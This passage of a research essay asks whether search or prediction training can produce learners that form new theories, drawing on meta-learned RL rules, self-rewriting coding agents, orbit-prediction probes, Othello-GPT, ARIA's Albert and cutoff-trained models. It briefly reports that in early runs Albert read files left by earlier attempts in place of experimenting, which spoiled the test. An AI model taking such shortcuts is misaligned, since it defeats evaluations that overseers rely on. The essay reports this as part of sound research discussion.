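In these examples, the inner learner stores what it learns in temporary activity. A search can also look for a rule that changes a network's parameters, which is a more lasting kind of learning. Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025).

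They trained many agents on 57 Atari games. A second network, the rule, took each agent's actions and the rewards that followed as input, and output targets for the agent to move towards. They then adjusted the rule by gradient descent so that agents trained with it would earn more reward. The resulting rule beat the best human-designed rules, including the one behind DeepMind's MuZero, on the same 57 games. It also did very well on other sets of games not used in the search. Finding it took about 600 million steps per game, roughly as much experience as three ordinary training runs.

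This is the best evidence so far that search can outdo people at designing a learner. However, people chose the form of the rule, the design of the agents, and gradient descent as the way to reach the targets. The rule produces agents that play video games well, so it is a better outer search for one sort of skill. Nobody has shown that agents trained with it are better at forming hypotheses.

AlphaEvolve evolves programs for problems that people give it, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues described in 2025, searches over the code of an agent. The agent is a language model with tools for writing software. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, shows it a record of a failure, and has it rewrite part of its own code. The new version attempts a set of programming problems and joins the archive if it still works. The first agent solved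 20% of the problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, and after 80 rounds the best agent solved 50%. On a second test, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. As in Avida, the best agent's ancestors included versions that scored worse than their parents.

In a control experiment, the agents being tested could improve, but the agent that changed them stayed the same. The best result on SWE-bench was about 39%. So getting better at programming also seems to have made the agents somewhat better at improving themselves. The improvements were mostly practical, such as better tools for editing files, or making several attempts and choosing the best.

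Later systems have gone further than the Darwin Gödel Machine. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) lets several agents share what they have learned, and reports 71% on SWE-bench Verified, against about 57% for the best earlier method of this type. *Hyperagents* (2026) also lets the agents rewrite the procedure for making changes, which the Darwin Gödel Machine kept fixed. But a language model supplied the ideas for each change, and in the Darwin Gödel Machine its parameters never changed. The variation was therefore far from blind, and much of the guidance came from human writing about software. These systems show that an agent can improve its tools, but they are weak evidence about whether a search without human text could produce a scientist.

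### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, doubts that engineers will get to AGI this way. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021) divides the idea he rejects into three parts. An outer search finds an inner algorithm. The search does most of the design work, so people can't say how the inner algorithm learns. The inner algorithm is then intelligent by itself, with the search switched off. Byrnes thinks that any two of these could be true together but that all three probably won't be. He expects people to write the learning algorithm themselves, and compares the human genome to the code for training a network rather than to the trained network.

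One of his reasons is that learning algorithms are a poor target for search. Search works well for things that are complicated and quick to test, such as a program that recognises trucks. The principles of a learning algorithm may be simple, but a single test can take weeks. If each test takes a month and shows only which of two versions is better, a search that runs one test at a time gains at most 120 bits of information in ten years, about as much as 15 typed characters.

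The experiments above avoided this difficulty by using tasks that take a fraction of a second. That works for slot machines, but the difficulty returns if the search has to reward something like the discovery of general relativity, which took Einstein eight years. So it matters whether theory-building can be practised in short tasks. Gopnik's experiments with children offer some hope that it can, at least for simple causes.

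Byrnes also argues that stored knowledge makes it harder for a search to produce a learner. If a search rewards a network for reading a biology textbook and then answering questions about it, a network that already knows biology will score just as well without reading. Evolution avoided this problem because a genome is too small to hold much knowledge. Dasgupta and colleagues avoided it by drawing a new set of causes each time, so there was no fixed answer to store. But there is only one real physics, so a search meant to produce physicists would have to train them on invented worlds.

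One commenter pointed out that machine learning differs from aircraft design because it already relies on enormous automated searches, and its results have improved greatly while the outer algorithm has changed little. The same commenter said that GPT-3 could already read an article and answer questions about it, so by Byrnes's definition it seemed to be a learning algorithm. Another asked whether GPT-3's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt counted as one. Byrnes answered that such learning can't keep building new ideas on new ideas for long, because a network's activity holds much less information than its parameters do. He thinks a person couldn't learn linear algebra without changing the connections in her brain. The second commenter replied that a machine could keep its new knowledge in an external memory, as people do with notebooks. A third suggested that the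 inner learner might eventually change its own parameters, using a method the outer search had found.

The evidence since then is mixed. The rule that Oh and colleagues found is a clear exception to Byrnes's 2021 claim that people had directly invented every learning algorithm his readers had heard of. When a commenter mentioned an earlier search of this type, Byrnes replied that people had set up its options to include known good algorithms, and that the result was a short formula anyone could read. The newer rule is a large network, and Oh and colleagues had to run experiments to find out what it does. But people still wrote most of the system around it, which fits Byrnes's expectation that search will adjust and complete designs that are mainly human.

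His objection is a prediction about engineers, so it does not affect the argument from evolution. If he is right, the designers of the first artificial theory-builder will have had a theory of learning. But they may have had no theory of planets or proteins, in which case their algorithm would still be theory-free in Pietsch's sense.

### New hypotheses or familiar ones?

A learner can be fast because it has very few possibilities to consider. The best possible agent under the objective J treats the distribution of training tasks as its prior. After a history H of actions and rewards it behaves as if it gave each task M the probability

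P(M | H) ∝ p(M) × P(H | M)

If a task never occurs in training, p(M) is zero, so Deutsch's complaint about Bayesians applies. The agent can only choose among hypotheses that the designer of the training tasks supplied.

Real networks only approximate this ideal, and sometimes do better than it would. Wang and colleagues trained some agents on pairs of slot machines in which one machine always had a 25% chance of paying out and the other 75%. These agents also did well when the chances were any two numbers that add up to 100%, but worse when the two chances were independent. In training, a machine that rarely paid meant that the other was good, so an agent that assumes this will keep switching between two bad machines. The agents had extended their hypothesis to new numbers but kept the assumption that the two chances were linked, whereas Einstein had to drop an assumption.

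As far as anyone has shown, the causal agents have the same limitation. The 408 test problems were new arrangements of familiar parts. All of them had five variables and simple effects, and none had a loop in which A affects B and B affects A. Every training problem had also included a hidden cause.

It isn't obvious that people do anything fundamentally different from search when they invent theories. Einstein, for example, took the mathematics of curved space from earlier mathematicians. If a learner's hypotheses include every program, as in Solomonoff's method, inventing a new theory means reaching a program it has never tried. The Darwin Gödel Machine can in principle write any program. So I think the useful question is how far a learner can go beyond its training tasks in a reasonable time.

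An experiment could measure this by training agents in thousands of invented worlds where each button lights a lamp with some fixed probability, regardless of earlier presses, and then putting them in a world where the lamp lights on every third press. An agent that keeps the old assumption will settle on a probability of 1/3 and lose about 0.92 bits of accuracy per press. An agent that supposes there is a hidden counter will soon lose almost nothing. Over 30 presses the difference is about 28 bits, so the observations are about 200 million times more probable under the counter hypothesis than under a fixed probability.

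One success of this sort wouldn't be enough, because an agent might get "every third press" from its architecture without having revised anything. Goldblum and colleagues found that even an untrained network favours repetitive sequences. The test would need many worlds with unrelated surprises, such as a hidden store that fills up and empties, or two buttons that affect each other. Researchers would have to know everything in the training data, which rules out ordinary language models. They would also want to see the agent choose presses that distinguish the old assumption from the new one, and then use the new idea in another world without rediscovering it.

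If agents could do this after training on worlds that contained none of these features, search would have produced a learner that goes beyond the hypotheses it was trained on. If they succeeded only when the designers added similar worlds to the training set, they would be working within a set of possibilities that people had defined. A failure in small networks would be less conclusive, because larger ones might succeed.

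## Whether a network trained to predict comes to hold a theory

Most large networks, unlike the agents in those experiments, learn only by predicting what comes next. Kepler's ellipse predicts the orbit of Mars without referring to any force, but a network that has to predict millions of different orbits might do best by computing the force that shapes them all. Researchers have tested this on simulated planets because they know the true law and can choose all the data the network receives.

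### A good predictor with bad forces

In 2025 Keyon Vafa and three colleagues at Harvard and MIT simulated ten million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* describes how they trained a transformer with 109 million parameters, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, to predict where the planets would go next. Transformers work with tokens, such as words, so the researchers divided each coordinate axis, from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU), into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token. One AU is the Earth's distance from the Sun. The training data contained 20 billion tokens.

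The network predicted the positions of planets in new solar systems very well. One step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet would stay where it was. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

To find out whether Newton's laws lay behind this, Vafa and colleagues invented the inductive-bias probe. It tests which generalisations a network's earlier training has led it to favour. The procedure is:

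1. Choose a theory and list what, according to it, determines the future. For a planet under Newton's laws, these are the masses and the planet's position and velocity relative to its star. Together they make up the state.
2. Invent small tasks whose answers depend only on the state. The researchers made 100 tasks with 100 examples each.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each task, which means continuing its training on the new examples.
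4. Compare the copies' answers for new orbits. If the network's bias fits the theory, orbits in similar states should get similar answers on task after task, and orbits in different states should often get different answers.

The orbit network did poorly. It often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

The researchers also fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet. They then used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits the data, to express its predictions in terms of the two masses and the distance. Newton's law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r². Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, including

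F ∝ [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂)

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. With a simple method that received the true state instead of a series of positions, the formula search found Newton's law in all five samples, so it was capable of finding the law. The strange formulas probably aren't laws that the network was following, because symbolic regression always returns a formula. If the predictions are erratic, that formula describes their errors.

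Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models whose training data certainly covered Newton's law: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, but the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces. Under Newton's law, the force multiplied by r², the squared distance from the sun, is the same at every position. In the published example, the force is 0.0000291 at (−26.06, −7.01), where r² ≈ 728, so the product is 0.0212. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), r² ≈ 657, so the force there should be 0.0212/657 ≈ 0.0000323. Most of the models' answers were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, and companies have since released much stronger models, but it shows that a system can contain the text of a law without applying it to unlabelled data.

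### What the bins did to the map

In *From Kepler to Newton*, released in February 2026, Ziming Liu and three colleagues at Stanford looked for the cause by examining the network that Vafa's team had published. The network represents each bin by a list of 768 numbers, which are random when training starts. The lists for two neighbouring bins are therefore no more alike at first than the lists for two bins at opposite ends of the solar system, and the network has to learn from data which bins are close together.

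The network learned the bins' positions only roughly. When Liu and colleagues used the best linear formula to recover each bin's coordinate from the list of numbers representing it, R² was about 0.86. In the recovered coordinates, a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds. Newton's law depends on the distance r, which a network can't calculate reliably from such inaccurate positions.

In small experiments with a point swinging back and forth along a line, the researchers measured how the map improves with the number of training tokens D and worsens with the number of bins V:

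1 − R² ≈ 0.52 D^(−1.15) V^(1.33)

With 10,000 tokens, this gives an R² of about 0.99 for 128 bins but only 0.87 for 1,024. If V grows tenfold, D must grow by a factor of 10^(1.33/1.15) ≈ 14 to keep the map equally good.

But the formula doesn't extend to the orbit network. For 7,000 bins and 20 billion tokens, it gives 1 − R² ≈ 0.0000001, but the actual value is 0.14. Liu and colleagues found that progress slows markedly with large amounts of data, so we can't use the formula to estimate how much more data the orbit network needed.

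The bins also make the force hard to detect. From one week to the next, the Sun's pull shifts the Earth about 0.0145 AU from where it would be if it had repeated the previous week's motion, which is about the width of one bin (0.0143 AU). For Jupiter, the shift is only about 4% of a bin, so a network that sees weekly positions can detect the pull only by combining many of them.

The first remedy is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, which makes the map unnecessary. But small errors build up when the network continues an orbit from its own predictions, and the predicted planet may crash into its star or fly away. The second remedy is to add random noise to the past positions during training, so the network learns to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, networks that used ordinary numbers beat those that used bins at every amount of data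 tested.

### Kepler or Newton, depending on the window

Even then, with a window of 100 past positions, the researchers could read the shape and orientation of the planet's ellipse from the network's internal activity almost perfectly, but the force less well. Their third remedy was to shorten the window to two positions, after which they could read the force better than the ellipse.

| Positions in the window | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
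|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

A short calculation shows why the window matters. If a planet's position is r(t) and its acceleration is a(t), its position one short step Δt later is roughly

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

The first two terms continue the last movement in a straight line, and the third adds the star's pull. For example, in a circular orbit of radius 1, with GM = 1 and Δt = 0.2, a planet moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0). A straight line would next take it to (1.020, 0.199). The pull adds (−0.04, 0), which gives (0.980, 0.199), correct to three decimal places. A network given 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue along it, but a network given only two can't, so it has to compute the pull to predict well.

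A planet's recorded positions can be reproduced by drawing a smooth curve through them or by deriving them from Kepler's ellipse. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats the ellipse as greater understanding, because one compact model produces all the observations. By that standard, Liu's long-window network achieved some understanding by fitting an ellipse, even though it did not find a force.

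The network with the long window also made better predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training that rewarded only accuracy would therefore have favoured Kepler's approach. Arpit (2026), in *CausalNTP*, claims more generally that transformers trained to predict the next token don't learn to rely only on the earlier tokens that are causally relevant, however large the model or the data set. For example, if the last two positions are known exactly, older ones add nothing to the physics, but they help a predictor that fits curves.

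### Who found the force?

One can read Liu's result as a success for generic learning. The network was an ordinary transformer, and nobody gave it a formula for gravity. The assumptions built into it were that nearby points are similar, that small errors shouldn't ruin a prediction, and that the immediate past matters most. These assumptions hold in much of physics and are far weaker than Newton's law.

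But the researchers supplied the decisive clue, a window of two, because they already knew that Newton's laws give the next position from the last two. Kepler couldn't have known to try that. If he had tried every window length and kept the best predictor, he would have kept a long one.

Newton's theory also couldn't have done better than Kepler's on this data. Vafa's team left out the planets' pull on one another and calculated each path from Kepler's equation for motion on an ellipse. So Kepler's ellipses are exactly right in these solar systems, and no planet strays from its path as Uranus did. Liu's simulated planets also moved around a single fixed star whose mass was always the same, so his network couldn't have learned how the force depends on the star's mass.

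In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu draws a similar conclusion. Several models of the world can fit a narrow set of observations equally well. He suggests training on more varied tasks, including chaotic motion, where Newton's laws still work but continuing a curve does not.

Variety in the training data may not be enough, though. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) tested five network designs on eight kinds of physical system, with three mixtures of training data and 25 sets of test conditions. More complex data and larger networks helped in some conditions but didn't reliably make the networks robust outside their training conditions.

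Other hints can help without revealing the law. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) used a smaller version of the binned orbit data and fine-tuned their networks on 25 known forces per orbit. They scored the direction of each predicted force by the cosine of its angular error, so 1 is perfect and 0 is a right angle off. An ordinary network scored 0.34 on average. A network that received positions relative to the star, and also learned how its internal representation of a planet should change as the planet moved, scored 0.54. Neither addition mentions force or mass, which supports the view that mild biases can provide much of the help a network needs. But a score of 0.54 is equivalent to every predicted direction being 57° off, and the result comes from a single training run of each network.

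### Was the force there all along?

Fine-tuning changes the network it is supposed to measure. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that this is why Vafa's team found no sign of the force in the network. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged, and fitted a linear formula to the activity of one of its later layers. On solar systems unlike those in training, the formula's output had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 for the fine-tuned network. A linear formula applied directly to the positions had a correlation of only 0.45, so the network's own computation accounted for part of the match.

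The researchers found that part of the damage arose because fine-tuning weakened the network's information about a planet's speed and distance, though not about its mass. For Jupiter, the fine-tuned network's forces had a correlation of about −0.9 with the true ones, as if the Sun were pushing the planet away. Fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have learned more than it had before. In a simulated supernova, where the original networks predicted badly, the linear formula's average error for the energy was 140%. Fine-tuning reduced it to 18%, apparently by teaching the network the task anew.

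This is a serious objection to using fine-tuning as a way to measure, but it is weaker evidence that the network had found Newton's law. The formula that Internò and colleagues found was 1/r² plus a leftover term that depends on the distance and the star's mass, whereas in Newton's law the masses multiply 1/r².

There is a further problem. Rearranging the equation for the next position gives

a(t) ≈ [r(t + Δt) − 2r(t) + r(t − Δt)] / Δt²

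Anyone with three accurate successive positions of a planet can calculate its acceleration, even if the positions came from Kepler's ellipse. Newton himself derived the force from Kepler's laws. So a force that researchers can read from a good predictor may be a consequence of its accuracy rather than how it predicts. Vafa and colleagues similarly argued that a probe of this sort can't show which of the many readable quantities the network uses.

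The most likely explanation is that the orbit network contained approximate information about force, and that ordinary fine-tuning overwrote this information instead of building on it.

### Othello: a representation that the network uses

The best evidence that a predictor can build and use an internal model comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs turns them over to her own colour. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained only on lists of moves. Its training data didn't include the board or the rules, but nearly all the moves it predicted were legal.

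The researchers trained a second, much smaller network to read the colour of each square from Othello-GPT's internal activity, and it did this well. They then changed the activity so that the smaller network's output matched a different board. Othello-GPT's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board. This shows that the representation of the board affects what Othello-GPT does, which the smaller network's accuracy alone could not show.

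At first only a nonlinear reader worked, so critics could suspect that the reader, not the network, was working out the board position. In 2023 Neel Nanda and two colleagues found that a linear reader was enough if it classified discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that Othello-GPT can't be a look-up table, because the original researchers had trained one version without any games that began with a particular opening move, and it still predicted legal moves in such games. Work on the question continues in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) and *MetaOthello* (2026), among others.

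Vafa and colleagues also applied their probe to Othello and to a simpler game, which MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* compares to a frog on a row of lily pads. The frog calls out "right", "left" or "stay", and the network must track the frog's position from the calls alone. All the networks predicted legal moves. With two pads they also generalised according to the frog's position, but they did so less and less as the number of pads rose to five.

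A transformer trained on Othello had a legal move as its top prediction 99.9% of the time. To test whether it generalised by board, it was then fine-tuned on small tasks in which every board had a random label, 0 or 1. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.70 for giving the same answer to the same board and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with random parameters, fine-tuned on the same tasks, scored 0.71 and 0.84. So training on Othello hadn't made the network more likely to generalise by board.

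Training on Othello had still taught the network something useful. When the task was to identify which colour had more discs, it raised accuracy from 75% to 96%. The researchers also fine-tuned a network to output whole boards, and found that a wrong board often allowed exactly the same moves as the right one. Learning to predict the next move had favoured the features of the board that affect that move.

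A board position isn't a theory, because it corresponds to the positions of the planets, while the rule for turning discs over corresponds to the law of gravity. In 2024 another group found that Othello-GPT works out the board with what they called a "bag of heuristics", many separate rules for particular patterns instead of one general rule.

### Is an encoded force a theory?

Suppose researchers edited the internal activations of Liu's short-window network, as others did with Othello-GPT, and found that increasing the encoded force made the predicted path bend more. The network would then be using something like Newton's force to make its predictions, but that wouldn't be enough to make it a theorist.

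People also use physics they can't state. Liu points out that anyone can judge where a thrown ball will land without knowing an equation. We don't normally say that a good catcher has a theory of gravity, though she has a useful model of falling. Someone who can state a theory can also change one part of it, such as the exponent in Newton's law. The probe results don't show that a network has a separate part for the exponent that someone could change without changing the rest.

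The orbit network can't revise its force either, because its parameters stay fixed after training. If the planets began to move differently, gradient descent could adjust the network to fit, but then the outer search, not the network, would be revising the force.

Software can derive a law from a network, as symbolic regression did for Internò's team, but people had set it to look for a force. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in probes, which find only what researchers already know to look for. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026), in *Sparse probes and murky physics*, ran into this problem with Walrus, a large network that simulates fluids and similar systems. They extracted more than 20,000 features from one layer and used a physicist's measure of swirling motion to decide which to examine. It remains unclear whether the network's internal workings agree with known physics, and an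 unknown law would be harder still to recognise.

### An experiment that would decide

A better experiment needs data that Kepler's laws can't explain. Researchers could include planets heavy enough to disturb one another, double stars, and spacecraft that fire their engines. A network that only continued ellipses would then make large errors.

The people who design the network also mustn't know the answer. One team could invent fifty laws of force. The pull might fall with the cube of the distance in some worlds, depend on speed in others, and depend on where the star was ten steps earlier in others. A second team, without knowing the laws, would choose one design and train it on every world. A window of two positions would fail in the worlds with a delay, so the designers would have to let the network learn how far back to look.

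The teams would read the force from the unchanged network, alter it, and check whether the predicted path changed as the law requires. They would also test how quickly the system adapts, for example by training it on an inverse-square world and then showing it a few orbits from an inverse-cube world, where most planets spiral into the star or away from it. A system that represents the force separately from the orbit should need far fewer examples than a new network because it can reuse most of what it has learned, while a system that represents only ellipses would have little to reuse.

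If one design found the right force in most of the worlds, mild biases would be enough. If the designers had to learn each law first and adjust the network to suit it, they would be supplying the theory. If a network passed the force tests but needed as many examples as an untrained one to adapt to the inverse-cube world, it would be a predictor with a useful internal quantity. To count as a theory-builder, the system would have to write down the law itself, notice when the law failed, and propose another.

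## Whether trained systems can find rules that were kept from them

Unlike the orbit networks, a language model can write down a law, test it with software tools and write another. But it was trained on physics textbooks, so it may recall the correct law of gravity rather than discover it. Researchers have two main ways to tell the difference. They can invent a world whose laws appear in no textbook, or they can train a model only on texts written before a discovery and see whether it makes that discovery.

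### Albert and the five invented worlds

ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, wanted to test the common claim that language models can find only simple consequences of rules they have already read. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes an AI scientist called Albert and five simulated worlds, covering chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Each world has about five laws, which make experiments turn out quite differently than they would on Earth. Albert must work out the laws using three to six simulated instruments.

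Albert is a language model that takes several roles in turn:

1. The explorer makes some first observations.
2. The theorist reads the results so far and proposes several hypotheses, some riskier than others, with an experiment for each.
3. The director chooses which hypothesis to test next.
4. The technician runs the experiment, with instructions to follow the plan and not to invent one.

The last three steps repeat until the director submits a theory or 24 hours have passed. A fifth role, the chronicler, condenses old records when they get too long for the model to read. The procedure is much like Popper's account of science. But people wrote the procedure, so Albert can show only whether a trained model makes good guesses within it.

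GPT-5.5 found all five laws of the chemistry world, and Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the causal world, Gemini found every law and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five in ecology, physics or genetics, which include some laws that no model ARIA tried found. Newer models scored much better than those released only six months earlier.

If the chemistry laws were new to GPT-5.5, the claim that ARIA tests is false. However, ARIA's scoring is generous. It ran each model three times in each world and kept the best run. A model with a one-in-three chance of finding every law in a single run has about a 70% chance (1 − (2/3)³) of doing so at least once in three runs. ARIA also subtracts nothing for wrong laws, so a theory with three right laws and thirty wrong ones scores as well as one with only the three right laws. The scoring is stricter about partly right laws, which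 get no credit. GPT and Gemini models did the marking, although they have agreed on every run so far and people have checked many of the results.

It is harder to judge how strange the laws were, because ARIA keeps them secret to keep them out of training data. Suppose gravity in the physics world falls with the cube of the distance. Albert would need only a new exponent in a familiar formula, which is much easier than thinking of a kind of quantity that no textbook mentions. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might*, Zahavy accepts that language models can pick the best explanation from known candidates, as a doctor does with diseases, but denies that they can invent a cause nobody has described. Outsiders can't tell whether Albert chose a known explanation or invented a new one. ARIA also worries that worlds built with help from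 AI models may suit AI models.

In some early runs, Albert could see the files left by earlier attempts and sometimes read them, which was easier than experimenting. This was a sensible way to find the laws, but it spoiled the test, so ARIA now isolates each run.

### Games without instructions

The ARC grid puzzles that Zahavy discusses also have invented rules. The ARC Prize Foundation released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. Its puzzles may combine several rules, or use a shape as a symbol whose meaning the solver has to work out. At launch, ordinary language models scored 0% and the best reasoning models only a few per cent. In February 2026, Google reported 84.6% for its Gemini 3 Deep Think.

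A grid puzzle provides all its evidence at once, so the solver never has to run an experiment. ARC-AGI-3, which followed in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. Players have to press buttons to find out what the controls do and what the aim is. People can solve all the games.

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) scores a system on each level by dividing the number of moves a person needs by the number the system needs, then squaring the result. A system that takes 40 moves where a person takes 20 scores (20/40)² = 25%. A very low score can therefore mean that a system worked out the rules but wasted many moves.

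| Date | System | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's context management | 99.9% |

The last two figures come from the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) and are for the same model on the same day. They differ because the model was run with two different harnesses, the software that shows it the state of the game and passes on its moves. A long game produces more history than a model can easily use, so some of it has to be left out. The standard harness treats every company's models alike, while the other uses features OpenAI designed for managing this history.

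The lower figure is the right one for comparing Astra with Claude Opus 5. If the extra software contains no hints about the games, the higher figure may be more relevant to whether a machine can find hidden rules, since human scientists also keep notebooks. Such help mattered less in a second task ARIA gave Albert, mixing 40 compounds to make the best material. ARIA found surprisingly little benefit from letting Albert write its own programs or keep general advice from one run to the next.

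Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost nothing to 62.7% in about six months, which suggests that language models may be able to learn rules by acting. But people can pick up the rules of these games in minutes, and companies can prepare their systems using the public sample games and thousands of similar ones they make themselves. A high score therefore shows that a system can quickly find small rules of a fairly familiar kind. The ARC Prize Foundation says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI.

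### Could a model trained up to 1911 find general relativity?

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, suggested testing whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could independently discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) repeats his question.

If a model were trained on everything published up to 1911, its training text would include the equivalence principle, the step that Zahavy considers the hardest. Einstein published the principle in 1907 and used it in 1911 to calculate how much the Sun bends starlight. A cutoff at the end of 1906 would test that step too.

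Telling a modern model to pretend that it is 1906 would take far fewer resources, but *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only indirectly connected to the question. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues turn landmark discoveries into puzzles without the technical terms, so that a model can't simply recite what it has read. But a model that has read many popular accounts of Einstein might recognise his thought experiment about a man falling from a roof even if the puzzle never mentions gravity.

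David Benrimoh, David Harel and three colleagues worked out a fuller procedure, the Einstein Test, in May 2026. A committee picks a past breakthrough, such as special relativity, and assembles everything people knew before it. The system trains only on this material. The testers then describe the problems that puzzled scientists at the time, without stressing the facts that turned out to matter. The system can ask for experiments. If scientists of the period had the result or could have got it, a team of experts supplies it. If the experiment was impossible with the equipment of the time, the system can design its own way of doing it, and the experts have it carried out. To pass, the system must produce a theory equivalent to the historical one, or better.

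Because the system can ask for experiments, the test avoids Pearl's objection to learning only from recorded data. But ending the test when the system presents a wrong answer as correct seems too strict, since that rule would have disqualified Einstein in 1913. A better rule would let the system find a mistake after publishing it.

### Three models trained on old text

Nobody has run the Einstein Test in full, but several groups have built cutoff models, which are language models trained only on text written before a chosen date.

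Michael Hla trained GPT-1900, a model with 3.3 billion parameters, on text from before 1900. When he described the results of famous physics experiments to it, its answers sometimes included the idea that light comes in definite quantities of energy, which is central to quantum theory. They also included the suggestion that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, which is central to general relativity. Hla thought the model was too small to reason properly.

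Levine and his colleagues built talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters, and trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. It can't take Hassabis's test, because by then people had been writing about general relativity for fifteen years. Its builders instead tested it on computer programming, which it couldn't have read about. They showed it a few Python programs and gave it 100 attempts at each of a set of new problems. It solved a few. In the best example, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie wrote the function that decodes it, which required changing only a plus sign to a minus sign. Its other correct programs were all one line long or slight changes to the examples, but larger models of this type do better than smaller ones.

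The model talkie is less impressive as a forecaster. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that, when asked about the world of 2026, talkie described steamships that would connect London and New York in ten days. The fastest liners of 1930 already crossed the Atlantic in about five days. Talkie probably gave this answer because its training text contains a large amount of nineteenth-century writing.

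*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on 54 billion tokens written between 1700 and 1913. The cutoff date suits Hassabis's question fairly well, but the training text doesn't. Almost 98% of it comes from one collection of books at Harvard, and scientific papers from the Royal Society make up 0.13%. The collection is mainly British and American, whereas Einstein published in German. Luo and colleagues tested how well the model understands language and whether it shows knowledge from after its cutoff, and they mention the Einstein test as a future use for such models.

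### How later knowledge gets in

A cutoff model can show that it discovered something only if the answer wasn't in its training text. One way to check is to measure how much descriptions of later events surprise it. If the model gives a description the probability P, then

surprise = −log₂ P / (length of the description in bytes)

A byte is about one letter of English. If the surprise for a 100-letter description rises from 1.0 to 1.2 bits per byte, the probability the model assigns to it falls by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million. Levine and colleagues measured the surprise for descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events. The average rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues found similar increases for several cutoff models but not for a modern one.

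The increase is gradual and begins before the cutoff, partly because people go on writing about events for decades. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), for example, describes a model of classical Chinese whose training text is supposed to stop at 1840. Most of the late material is court chronicles that end in 1820, because officials didn't compile the next set until 1856. Other models of older Chinese text also show a rise, even when their training text doesn't stop at 1840. The curve therefore shows roughly how much text about each period a model was trained on, but because it averages over thousands of events, it can't rule out a few leaked pages.

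Luo and colleagues therefore also asked the models about individual events. They took 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines, removed those whose descriptions mentioned a year, and kept the 1,744 that a modern model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, could explain and date correctly. The cutoff models then explained the same events, and Gemini marked their answers. In the table, the lower figure in each range counts only answers with the right year and some other correct information, while the higher figure ignores the year.

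| Model | Text up to | Earlier events recalled | Later events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6–13.5% | 0–0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2–20.3% | 0.1–0.6% |
| talkie | 1930 | 34.5–53.3% | 0–0.9% |

The figures in the last column underestimate how much has leaked, because a model often can't produce on request something it has read. The 0.9% for talkie is only about nine events out of 1,025, but talkie recalled no more than about half of the events that people had written about before its cutoff. Recall also depends on the form of the model, since talkie recalled only 2.9% of those earlier events by the stricter standard before it was trained as a conversation partner.

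Talkie's builders found that it contains some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Yet when someone asked whether a second world war was coming, its answer was no, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". Direct questions evidently don't reveal everything a model has learned.

Much of the leaked material comes from misdated texts. Libraries often list a journal under the year of its first volume, so later volumes pass a filter that checks only that year. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to this cause. Old books may also have modern prefaces and footnotes. Transcribing scanned pages can add later facts too, because the most accurate transcription software uses modern AI models, which sometimes insert things that aren't on the page.

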